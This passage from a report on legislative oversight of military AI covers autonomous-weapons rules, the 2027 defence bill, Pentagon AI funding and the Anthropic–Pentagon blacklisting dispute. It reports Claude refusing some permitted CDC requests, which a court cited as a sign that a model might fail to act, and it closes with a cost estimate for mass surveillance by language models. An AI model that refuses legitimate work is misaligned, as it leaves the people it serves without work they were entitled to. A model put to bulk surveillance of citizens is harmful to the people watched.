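The administration has also put the intelligence chief in charge of coordinating AI policy. On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI) under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, according to Trump's announcement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

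The Super Intelligence Force has no troops, despite its name. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* describes it as a task force, not a conventional regulator, that will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious groups and others. Clayton has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend how the government should respond. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that the force will review how the government learns of AI-related hacks and other incidents, and recommend improvements under existing law.

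It can make sense to choose an intelligence chief as coordinator because he has access to secret information about foreign AI programmes and cyberattacks that a civilian regulator might not see. A single coordinator could also stop agencies from working against each other. But the government may then treat AI as a national security matter by default, though it also affects schools, jobs and the police. Intelligence officials are used to answering legislators in closed sessions, and much of their evidence will be secret.

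Trump said he had modelled the Super Intelligence Force on the Space Force, but Congress created the Space Force by law in 2019 and can change its structure and budget. The Super Intelligence Force is based on a presidential announcement. Senate committees can question Clayton as director of national intelligence, a role for which the Senate confirmed him, but legislators have not given the task force any duties, such as publishing its report.

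### From sole launch authority to autonomous weapons

Congress has the power to declare war, raise armed forces and make rules for them, while the president commands them. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress agrees to the operation. Presidents have often disputed or avoided these limits. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, lists strikes in Venezuela, maritime interdictions in the Caribbean and the war with Iran as recent operations with little congressional oversight or authorisation.

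The president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and Congress has no part in the decision. Advisers may give an opinion, but nobody else has to agree, and the order can reach launch crews within minutes. The rule that two people must act together applies to the crews who handle and launch the weapons, not to the president. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but they would have very little time to decide whether it was illegal.

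The president's sole authority to use nuclear weapons grew out of Truman's decisions, not from an explicit act of Congress. After the bombing of Nagasaki, he ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express approval, and a 1948 policy document kept the choice with the president. Truman wanted to keep that choice away from the generals, so what now looks like unchecked power began as a form of civilian control. Since 2016, Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have proposed requiring a declaration of war before a president can use nuclear weapons first, but Congress has not passed their bill. Once forces, plans and allies' expectations depend on one person's authority, legislators find it very hard to take some of it back.

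American policy on autonomous weapons has also developed mostly inside the executive branch. The Pentagon defines these as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Its main rules are in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most of these weapons before development and again before the forces use them, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

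A directive was the obvious way to set policy on autonomous weapons in 2012, because the secretary of defense already had authority over the department, few such weapons existed, and officials could write and revise a directive much faster than Congress could agree on a definition. Many legislators also hesitate to restrict American forces when rivals may not restrict theirs. But the secretary can weaken or cancel a directive without a vote, and breaking it is not necessarily illegal. Congress has so far mostly asked for information. Since 2023 it has required the Pentagon to report changes to the directive, and it later required regular reports on the autonomous weapons the department approves and uses.

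### The 2027 defence authorization bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed to go much further in June 2026, in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes its main provisions on AI:

- The requirement for appropriate human judgment, and the directive's review process, would become law.
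- Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control.
- The military would have to keep records of the data and logic that a system used to select targets.
- A central register would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- Nobody could use AI to make a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The record of how software selects targets may be the most valuable one to a legislature. Today a committee investigating a mistaken strike can question the officer who chose the target. If software chose it, there may be nobody who can explain why, and the committee would need that record to find out.

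The bill does not try to stop autonomous weapons. The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and endorsed a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. The bill left out a proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets and was less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals. It also assigned realistic testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds. An underfunded office might approve weapons it has barely tested, which would make its approval misleading.

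The provisions had bipartisan support in committee. They follow a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted into its draft. But on 14 July, Senate Democrats blocked the whole authorization bill in protest at the war with Iran. The motion to take it up won 50 votes to 46 but needed 60. The House passed its own version a week later, by 216 votes to 212. Aspen Public Radio's *Colorado congressional members make a last push in lame duck session* (2026) still listed the bill as unfinished on 29 November. At the beginning of December it was in final negotiations, and party leaders were considering combining it with a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*.

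If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both versions expire. The AI provisions might still survive, because Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee in the new Congress and could put them in the next bill. The larger uncertainty is whether the executive would obey them. War on the Rocks reports that the administration has refused to follow some parts of the previous year's act, or denied that Congress had the authority to impose them. If the executive did not obey the AI provisions, Congress would have to use its control of funding, investigations or, as a last resort, impeachment.

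### Europe's exemption

Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act exempts systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The law's preamble explains that EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is a better framework for regulating weapons.

The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army buys software to recognise faces on a battlefield, the software is exempt, but the Act applies if the police later use it to look for suspects in a crowd. Domestic intelligence agencies are a harder case, because a government that describes a protest movement as a threat to national security could claim the exemption for the systems it uses to watch it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that governments could not escape EU law on telephone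 data merely by citing national security, but that case was about duties on telecoms companies, and the AI Act's exemption is explicit.

Oversight therefore falls to national parliaments, some of which have stronger oversight powers than Congress. German governments need the Bundestag's consent to send armed forces into combat abroad, and for decades the defence ministry has had to take each purchase above 25 million euros to the budget committee. In 2020 the Social Democrats used their position in parliament to hold up armed drones. The budget committee approved them in April 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The case shows that a legislature can stop a weapon for a time, though supporters of the drones would say the delay was harmful.

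### Paying for autonomous warfare

Congress's strongest regular power over the military is its control of money. The Pentagon must request funding every year, and committees can ask how it spent the last budget before approving the next. The administration's current requests are an unusually large test of this power. It asked to raise spending on autonomous warfare from $225 million in fiscal 2026 to about $55 billion in fiscal 2027, roughly 240 times as much. It also asked for $46 billion for AI infrastructure that the government would own.

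The administration sought most of this through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by a simple majority. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that a $350 billion reconciliation request included $53.6 billion for drones and all of the $46 billion for AI infrastructure. Republicans could have passed it without Democratic votes. The Pentagon argued that reconciliation would give it more flexibility for large, one-time investments, and data centers fit that description. But a department that gets several years' money at once has less need to satisfy a committee the following year. By the end of fiscal 2026, the Pentagon had committed about 97% of the $152 billion it received from a 2025 reconciliation law, according to Greenberg Traurig.

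Government ownership of data centers could also remove a source of information for legislators. When the Pentagon rents computing power, the company supplying it may know roughly how much the Pentagon uses, and the company's staff may notice a change. If the Pentagon runs models in its own data centers, legislators will depend more on what it chooses to report. But Congress would have a clearer right to inspect a government building than a company's.

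Congress has not given the administration what it wanted. The House's budget resolution allowed only $60 billion for defence through reconciliation, and a Senate committee proposed the same figure. The administration's plans for drones and AI infrastructure alone would have cost almost $100 billion. House appropriators, who write the annual spending bills, called the funding plan "risky and uncoordinated". Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee then moved nearly $69 billion of the request into their regular annual bill. That bill would give drone and counter-drone programmes $6.2 billion, including $3 billion more for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, according to the committee's *Defense, 2027*.

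Here, members of the president's own party were defending Congress's powers without opposing autonomous weapons. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee criticises the slow purchase of new technology and asks for "steady, predictable, and consistent" increases instead of one-time sums. If the committee gets its way, the drone programme will grow more slowly, but the Department of Defense will have to justify it every year.

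The war with Iran shows how useful an annual funding deadline can be to a legislature. Government funding was due to run out on 11 December 2026, and Democratic senators wanted any extension to block money for offensive operations against Iran unless Congress authorised them. Their proposal would still let American forces defend themselves, but the Pentagon would have to report spending on self-defence to Congress within three days, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *ديمقراطيون يسعون إلى قطع تمويل الحرب على إيران* (2026). Republicans had resisted limits on the war for months. On 3 December, Anews' *Senate Republicans consider Iran war funding limits to avert shutdown* (2026) reported that they might now accept some in return for money to replace munitions. There was no deal yet, and the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee said he would not send Trump a bill that the president would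 refuse to sign.

Presidents can sometimes find other money for a project that Congress declines to fund. When Congress refused to pay for all of Trump's border wall in 2019, he declared an emergency and took billions of dollars from military construction. Congress has more power before an administration buys data centers and drones, because an administration that already owned them would need much less new money to use them.

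### Speed

Legislatures are slow partly by design. Hearings give opponents time to speak, and successive votes give members a chance to change their minds. At the start of December, the 2027 authorization bill had been in Congress for nearly six months, and its rules on autonomous weapons were still not law. By contrast, a cyberattack may last minutes, and a drone swarm has to respond to a threat in seconds.

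Nuclear weapons are again the extreme case. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to reach the United States from Russia, which leaves a president perhaps ten minutes to decide how to respond. No legislature can take part in such a decision. Military AI could extend this problem to much smaller conflicts. A government might disable another country's power grid and withdraw before the 48-hour report to Congress was due, and long before reaching the 60-day limit on hostilities.

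Legislators can still decide in advance what a commander may do without asking them. They could, for example, allow automatic defence against incoming missiles but require separate authorisation for autonomous attacks on people. They could also require records and examine them afterwards, possibly using AI to search logs too long for committee staff to read. Advance permission is risky because it is easily left in place. Congress authorised force against those responsible for the attacks of September 2001, and presidents of both parties relied on that law for more than two decades, including against groups that did not exist when it passed. An authorisation that expired after two years would force members to vote again, with evidence of how commanders had used it.

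### The case for secrecy and a single commander

Someone who takes foreign threats seriously could accept all of this and still want less congressional involvement. Some secrets lose their value as soon as an enemy learns them, whereas a tank remains useful after the enemy has seen it. If an American model finds a flaw in Chinese air-defence software, a hint is enough for China to start looking for the flaw, which it can then repair. Every additional legislator or staff member who knows about the flaw increases the risk, even if all of them are loyal, because foreign spies can hack their phones.

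Waiting for legislative approval can also leave a country open to attack. If China or Russia automated its defences while the United States waited for a vote, a rival might conclude that a quick attack would succeed. Allies who rely on American protection would have reason to worry about the next government shutdown. The Senate blocked the 2027 authorization bill over Iran, not its AI provisions, and a military that needs new rules for drones could reasonably object to waiting for that dispute to end. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Cybernews, that "the risk of not being first is high".

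A single commander may be better for accountability. Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist* No. 70 (1788) that one president could act with "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch", and that the public could more easily blame one person than a council whose members blamed one another. If the president orders a disastrous attack, voters know who is responsible, which would be harder to establish if six committees had approved it. Truman's control of the bomb also protected the country from generals who might have used it on their own initiative. Autonomous weapons could raise the same concern, and most people would rather have an elected president in charge of them than a colonel or a software company.

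These arguments are strong enough to rule out a vote before each operation or public access to targeting plans. They are much weaker reasons to keep the rules secret. An enemy learns little from knowing how many autonomous weapons officials have approved, how often they have waived a review, or that a human must approve a nuclear launch. The record on leaks also supports secrecy less than it first seems to. The congressional leaders who knew about the Manhattan Project kept quiet, while the Soviet Union learned how to build the bomb from scientists inside the project, such as Klaus Fuchs.

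Hamilton's argument also holds only if the public can find out that a president gave an order, because otherwise it can't blame him for it. With a secret AI system, it may be unclear whether a president, an officer or a badly tested model caused a disaster. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy dealt with a similar problem by giving eighteen legislators access to nuclear secrets while the president kept command of the weapons. A committee on military AI could do the same if its members could see the models' records and suppliers could answer its questions without first asking the White House what to leave out.

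## The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute: whether a company can limit military use

A company that supplies AI to the armed forces can refuse to let them use it for certain purposes. Anthropic did this in 2026, and the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a risk to national security. Two federal courts then disagreed about whether the Pentagon had acted lawfully.

Most accounts of the dispute come from people with a stake in it. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and it is preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Its rivals can win the work it loses. The Pentagon was Anthropic's customer, then judged the risk, and then became the defendant. The fullest account of the facts is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026),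 from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Her description of the technology relies largely on sworn statements by Anthropic's staff, which the government did not rebut.

### The two exclusions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but never mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon worked under these terms without calling them a security risk. It also gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

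In autumn 2025, the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its department-wide AI platform. It asked for what is now called an "any lawful use" term, a contract clause that lets the government use a purchased AI model for any lawful purpose. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include this clause. Anthropic agreed to drop its other restrictions but kept the two exclusions.

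Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for limiting autonomous warfare and surveillance. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. A better model could remove that objection. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A better model might prevent the unintended collection, but it would also make possible more that the law does not address.

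Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either exclusion on Claude Gov. Lin's order describes the terms as purely contractual. The company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter a model or switch it off once the Pentagon had installed it. If an officer had used Claude to search Americans' messages in bulk, Anthropic might never have found out.

### The deadline

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to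 provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because together they treat Claude as both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused to give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

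On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customer emails.

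The Pentagon completed the paperwork afterward. Emil Michael, its technology chief, had been negotiating the contract with Amodei, and on 2 March he also wrote the four-page memo that set out the risk. Hegseth signed the designations the next day, and Anthropic received them on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and told him, "I think we are very close here."

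### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described terms that sounded very close to what Anthropic had asked for. He said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, including by autonomous weapons.

But OpenAI had accepted use for all lawful purposes. In the excerpts it published, the limit on autonomous weapons applies where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, whereas Anthropic's exclusion would have applied whatever the policy was. The difference matters because the Pentagon's directive does not require a person to approve each shot. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against the intentional surveillance of Americans.

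OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it signed, so a later secretary could not loosen the rules for its models. It also says that its models run only in the cloud and that it keeps control of the safety software around them. If so, its protection may be stronger in practice than Anthropic's, which depended on the Pentagon's word. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, but he was writing about a competitor on the day it took over his customer. Without the full contract, outsiders cannot tell who is right.

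### Judge Lin's ruling

A supply-chain risk designation is a formal finding that lets a US agency exclude a supplier on national security grounds. Hegseth made the finding under two laws. Congress passed the first, now 10 U.S.C. 3252, because it feared foreign suppliers could open the Pentagon's networks to attack. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under the second law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so on 9 March Anthropic filed one case there and another in California.

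Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled on the whole California case on 27 August. Section 3252 applies when an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system, or "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it. Lin read this as a rule about covert attacks, whereas Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. She found no articulable reason to expect the company to commit sabotage.

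The government's account of the danger also changed during the case. In his memo, Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. When Anthropic's staff swore that this was impossible, the government argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each version and decides whether to install it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left only its claim that it could no longer trust the company.

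The designation also had procedural faults. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must determine that less intrusive measures would not work and tell congressional committees which ones he considered. Hegseth sent six identical letters that did not discuss any such measures. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. These rules are meant to ensure that someone other than the offended official examines the case, and that Congress can ask why a simpler remedy, such as ending the contract, was not enough.

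Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. To prove such a violation, a company must show that its speech was constitutionally protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

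The government argued that it would have done so, because it acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term. Lin was not persuaded, because Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years and the private negotiations had stayed polite and continued even after the designation. She concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. In his announcement, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael complained in his memo of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". At the hearing, Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no.

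She also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before excluding it. But she rejected the company's argument that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and she stressed that the Pentagon was free to buy AI from someone else.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having a court manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war.

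On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, in an opinion written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Section 4713 is worded more broadly than section 3252, covering the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes Anthropic's later petition, which says the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

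Once motive was irrelevant, the question was whether Claude might fail to do what the Pentagon needed, not whether Anthropic might betray the Pentagon. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

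The majority relied on two incidents. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from researchers at the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The other incident was a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation overseas. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's conclusion that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", and that the Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

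Lin had considered the same incidents and gave them little weight. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. In the other case, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a comment to a software vendor, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of hostility. They are somewhat better evidence of unreliability, since a model that refuses a harmless medical question could conceivably refuse a military one. But the Pentagon could have tested Claude Gov for this, and the CDC's experience with a different version is a poor substitute.

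The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI. It found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Steptoe, she would have required malicious intent under section 4713 as well, which would have made the designation unlawful. In her view, Congress aimed the law at threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not at an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

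### How two courts reached opposite results

| Question | Judge Lin, section 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk? | An adversary | Any person |
| Does the supplier's motive matter? | Yes | No |
| How far should the court defer to the Pentagon? | Considerably, but the Pentagon needs some evidence of possible sabotage | Very far, so a reasonable worry about reliability is enough |
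| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did the lack of a hearing beforehand matter? | Yes | No, because it would not have changed the decision |

The first two rows do not conflict. The laws are worded differently, so the government can lose under one and win under the other on the same facts. Steptoe notes that the D.C. Circuit did not dispute Lin's view that section 3252 requires a bad motive, or her finding that Anthropic had none.

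The courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted, and the record contains evidence for both answers. Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February concerned the contract term, and he carried out his threat when Anthropic did not accept it, which supports the D.C. Circuit's view. But Michael's memo lists Anthropic's conduct in the press among the things that raised the risk. The ban on all commercial activity also went far beyond what was needed to replace a supplier, and the government later conceded that no statute authorised it. The refusal probably led to the exclusion, and anger at the public criticism probably made it much harsher. Lin was reviewing Trump's and Hegseth's announcements along with the formal designation, so her review included the harshest measures, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion under section 4713.

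The two courts also treated Hegseth's certainty differently. He had announced the result before his staff wrote the justification, which Lin saw as a sign that the justification was a pretext. According to Anthropic's petition, the D.C. Circuit's majority reasoned that the lack of a prior hearing did no harm because a hearing "would not have affected" his decision. Under that reasoning, an official who has already made up his mind has less need to hold a hearing than one who might listen, even though the right to be heard exists largely to protect people from officials who have already decided.

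Politics is an incomplete explanation. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and Joe Biden appointed Lin, but Henderson is a Republican appointee too.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors "into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

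The majority's reasoning could apply to nearly every AI supplier. Every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests and replaces old models with new ones. If OpenAI controls the safety software around its models, as it says it does, it too can make them refuse an order. This has no consequences for OpenAI at present because the Pentagon has no quarrel with it. But when a secretary uses such a broad power only against the supplier he is angry with, the others have a reason to stay on good terms with him.

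### Should a company have a veto?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. If every supplier added its own exclusions, the armed forces would be bound by many different private rules that no legislature had approved, and a commander might learn mid-battle that a system would not do what he needed. The objection applies whatever the company's politics. In 2022, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to activate his Starlink satellite internet service near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Many people who admire Amodei's refusal dislike Musk's, but in both cases an unelected executive decided what an army could do with his product.

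Anthropic's defenders can answer that its terms would have stopped the Pentagon only from using Claude for two purposes. The Pentagon could still have pursued those purposes with another company's model, for example to build an autonomous weapon. It also knew the exclusions in advance, so it could plan around them, which Ukraine could not do with Musk's decision.

One disputed detail complicates this answer. Michael told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. They may have meant this as a compromise, but an officer who must call a company for permission during an attack is much closer to facing a veto than one who already knows that Claude is unavailable for that purpose. A rigid exclusion is better than a flexible one in this respect, although it looks less cooperative.

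Whether a company can limit military use also depends on how many suppliers there are. The Pentagon had alternatives in February 2026. If one company's model were far ahead of the rest, that company's refusal could leave the United States without a capability. That would be a strong reason for the government to have more than one supplier or develop its own model.

### The right to decline

Companies are normally free to choose what they sell and on what terms, and even some of Anthropic's critics accept this. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, writes that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business". In Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, he objects instead to a supplier that takes on critical military work while reserving control over lawful uses of its technology.

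The Pentagon's best argument is that it could not get rid of Claude just by not buying it, because other contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the government. It needed a way to keep Claude out of their work too. If a missile defence system contains a model that may refuse, it makes little difference who supplied the model. Lin replied that Michael's memo never gave this reason, and that ordinary procurement rules already have ways of dealing with subcontractors. Still, an exclusion limited to weapons and other critical systems would have been easy to defend, since a company that declines some military work can hardly object to losing that work.

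A company can reasonably complain if the government calls it an enemy of the country. Seventeen former national security officials, who served under presidents of both parties, supported Anthropic's petition partly for this reason. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their warning that the ruling lets any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor". They add that no developer can promise to make its products safe if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes might lead to a designation.

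### What "lawful" leaves open

An "any lawful use" term excludes only what the law prohibits. No American statute bans autonomous weapons, and surveillance law has large gaps where agencies already hold data or can buy it.

The clause also doesn't specify who decides what is lawful. In practice, government lawyers decide first, often in secret, and a court may review their decision only if someone affected finds out. Suppose officials asked a model to combine location records, purchases and social media posts to rank a million Americans by their likelihood of joining a protest. The supplier might think this plainly unconstitutional. Under the clause, it could object only by arguing that the government's lawyers had misread the law, and it might lack the clearance to learn what they had concluded.

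Supporters of the clause reply that all laws have gaps, and that in a democracy elected legislators and judges fill them, not suppliers. A company's own terms can be just as vague. It is unclear, for example, whether "mass" surveillance includes searching every passenger's record at an airport, and Anthropic's lawyers would have no better claim than the Pentagon's to decide. An "any lawful use" term at least adjusts automatically when Congress changes the law. This reply is persuasive about who should have the final say, but less so about the period before Congress acts, when the executive both benefits from the gap and interprets it.

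### Leaving it to Congress

If neither a company nor the executive branch should set the limits on military use alone, Congress is the obvious choice. A statute would bind the Pentagon and every supplier, and would remain in force when chief executives and defense secretaries change. It would also spare companies from choosing between their principles and their contracts. Amodei has called for regulation of all the leading American AI companies.

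Congress has been slow to act, however, and its rules on autonomous weapons were still pending in the annual defence bill at the start of December. Delay has consequences because the "any lawful use" term applies in the meantime. Legislators also know less than developers about what a model can do reliably. Amodei's claim that Claude was not ready for autonomous warfare is about engineering, and Congress would have needed help from Anthropic, a rival or the Pentagon's own testers to assess it.

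The positions can be partly combined. A supplier could keep an exclusion until Congress legislates on the subject, then follow the statute. The Pentagon could accept such exclusions where it has another supplier, but insist on an unrestricted model for systems that troops depend on. This would not satisfy someone who thinks a company should never restrict a lawful order, or someone at Anthropic who would still object to mass surveillance after Congress authorised it.

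### Courts and suppliers as checks

The courts stopped the government's broadest measures. Lin blocked them 17 days after Anthropic sued, faster than most legislatures could have acted, and the government did not ask for an emergency stay of her order. Her final ruling still protects Anthropic from Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

But the Pentagon can still exclude Anthropic under section 4713. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government "only had to win once". When several laws give an agency similar powers, a court may achieve little by enforcing the conditions of one if another has fewer. It is also unclear how far the surviving designation reaches. Steptoe reported in October that the Pentagon had not yet posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly. In the meantime, National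 Law Review advises defence contractors to treat the exclusion as binding.

Both courts were reviewing how the government had treated Anthropic. Nobody had asked them to decide whether the Pentagon may use AI to watch Americans or to kill without human approval, so they didn't. Neither ruling protects citizens from surveillance, except that Lin's makes it somewhat safer for the next supplier to speak up.

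Anthropic's refusal did not deny the Pentagon a capable model, because OpenAI was ready to supply one the same day. A refusal by one company mostly changes who does the work. It would have had more effect if other companies had joined in. Some of their staff wanted them to take Anthropic's concerns seriously, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity. For accountability, the most useful result of the refusal may have been that it turned an obscure contract clause into a public dispute, which gave legislators and voters information they would otherwise have lacked.

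The dispute informed the public, but it was expensive for Anthropic. The company told the court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50 to 100%, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. Trade associations of government contractors said their members feared similar treatment. A smaller company might not have survived long enough to win in court.

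Unlike most suppliers, Anthropic had something the government badly wanted. In April, weeks after calling the company a national security risk, the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model, which is particularly good at finding flaws in software. A supplier in that position can refuse some of the government's demands more easily than one that is easy to replace. A supplier is most effective as a check when the government cannot do without it, but that is also when Hegseth's objection to a private veto is strongest.

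## AI surveillance by democratic governments

Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans partly because AI can do things that lawmakers did not foresee. For example, it lowers the cost of analyzing information about citizens. Governments have usually been able to collect more of this information than they could afford to read, which protected people even where no law did. In a 2012 Supreme Court case about police who had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for four weeks, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the greatest protections of privacy before computers were practical. Following a car for a month took a large team of officers, so the police would do it only in an important case.

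Even a dictatorship needed many people to carry out surveillance. East Germany's Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and well over 100,000 informers. A democratic government could hardly hire so many people without its legislature noticing the cost, and some of the recruits would probably talk to reporters.

### The cost of reading a million people's messages

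A language model can read and summarise messages. Software can also link records, for instance by inferring that a phone that is at one address every night belongs to the person who pays the electricity bill there. And it can rank people, perhaps by how hostile to the government their messages seem.

Suppose a million people each write 600 words of messages a day. At 250 words a minute, analysts would need 40,000 hours to read one day's messages, so the job would take 5,000 analysts working eight-hour days. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each person's 600 words are about 800 tokens, and instructions might add another 200, for a total of a billion tokens a day across the group. Suppose the model also writes a 100-token summary for each person. The model prices are those OpenAI published in August 2025.

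| Reader | Price | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 analysts | $50 an hour (assumed) | $2,000,000 |
| GPT-5, a frontier model in 2025 | $1.25 per million tokens read, $10 per million written | $2,250 |
| GPT-5 nano, a small model | $0.05 per million tokens read, $0.40 per million written | $90 |

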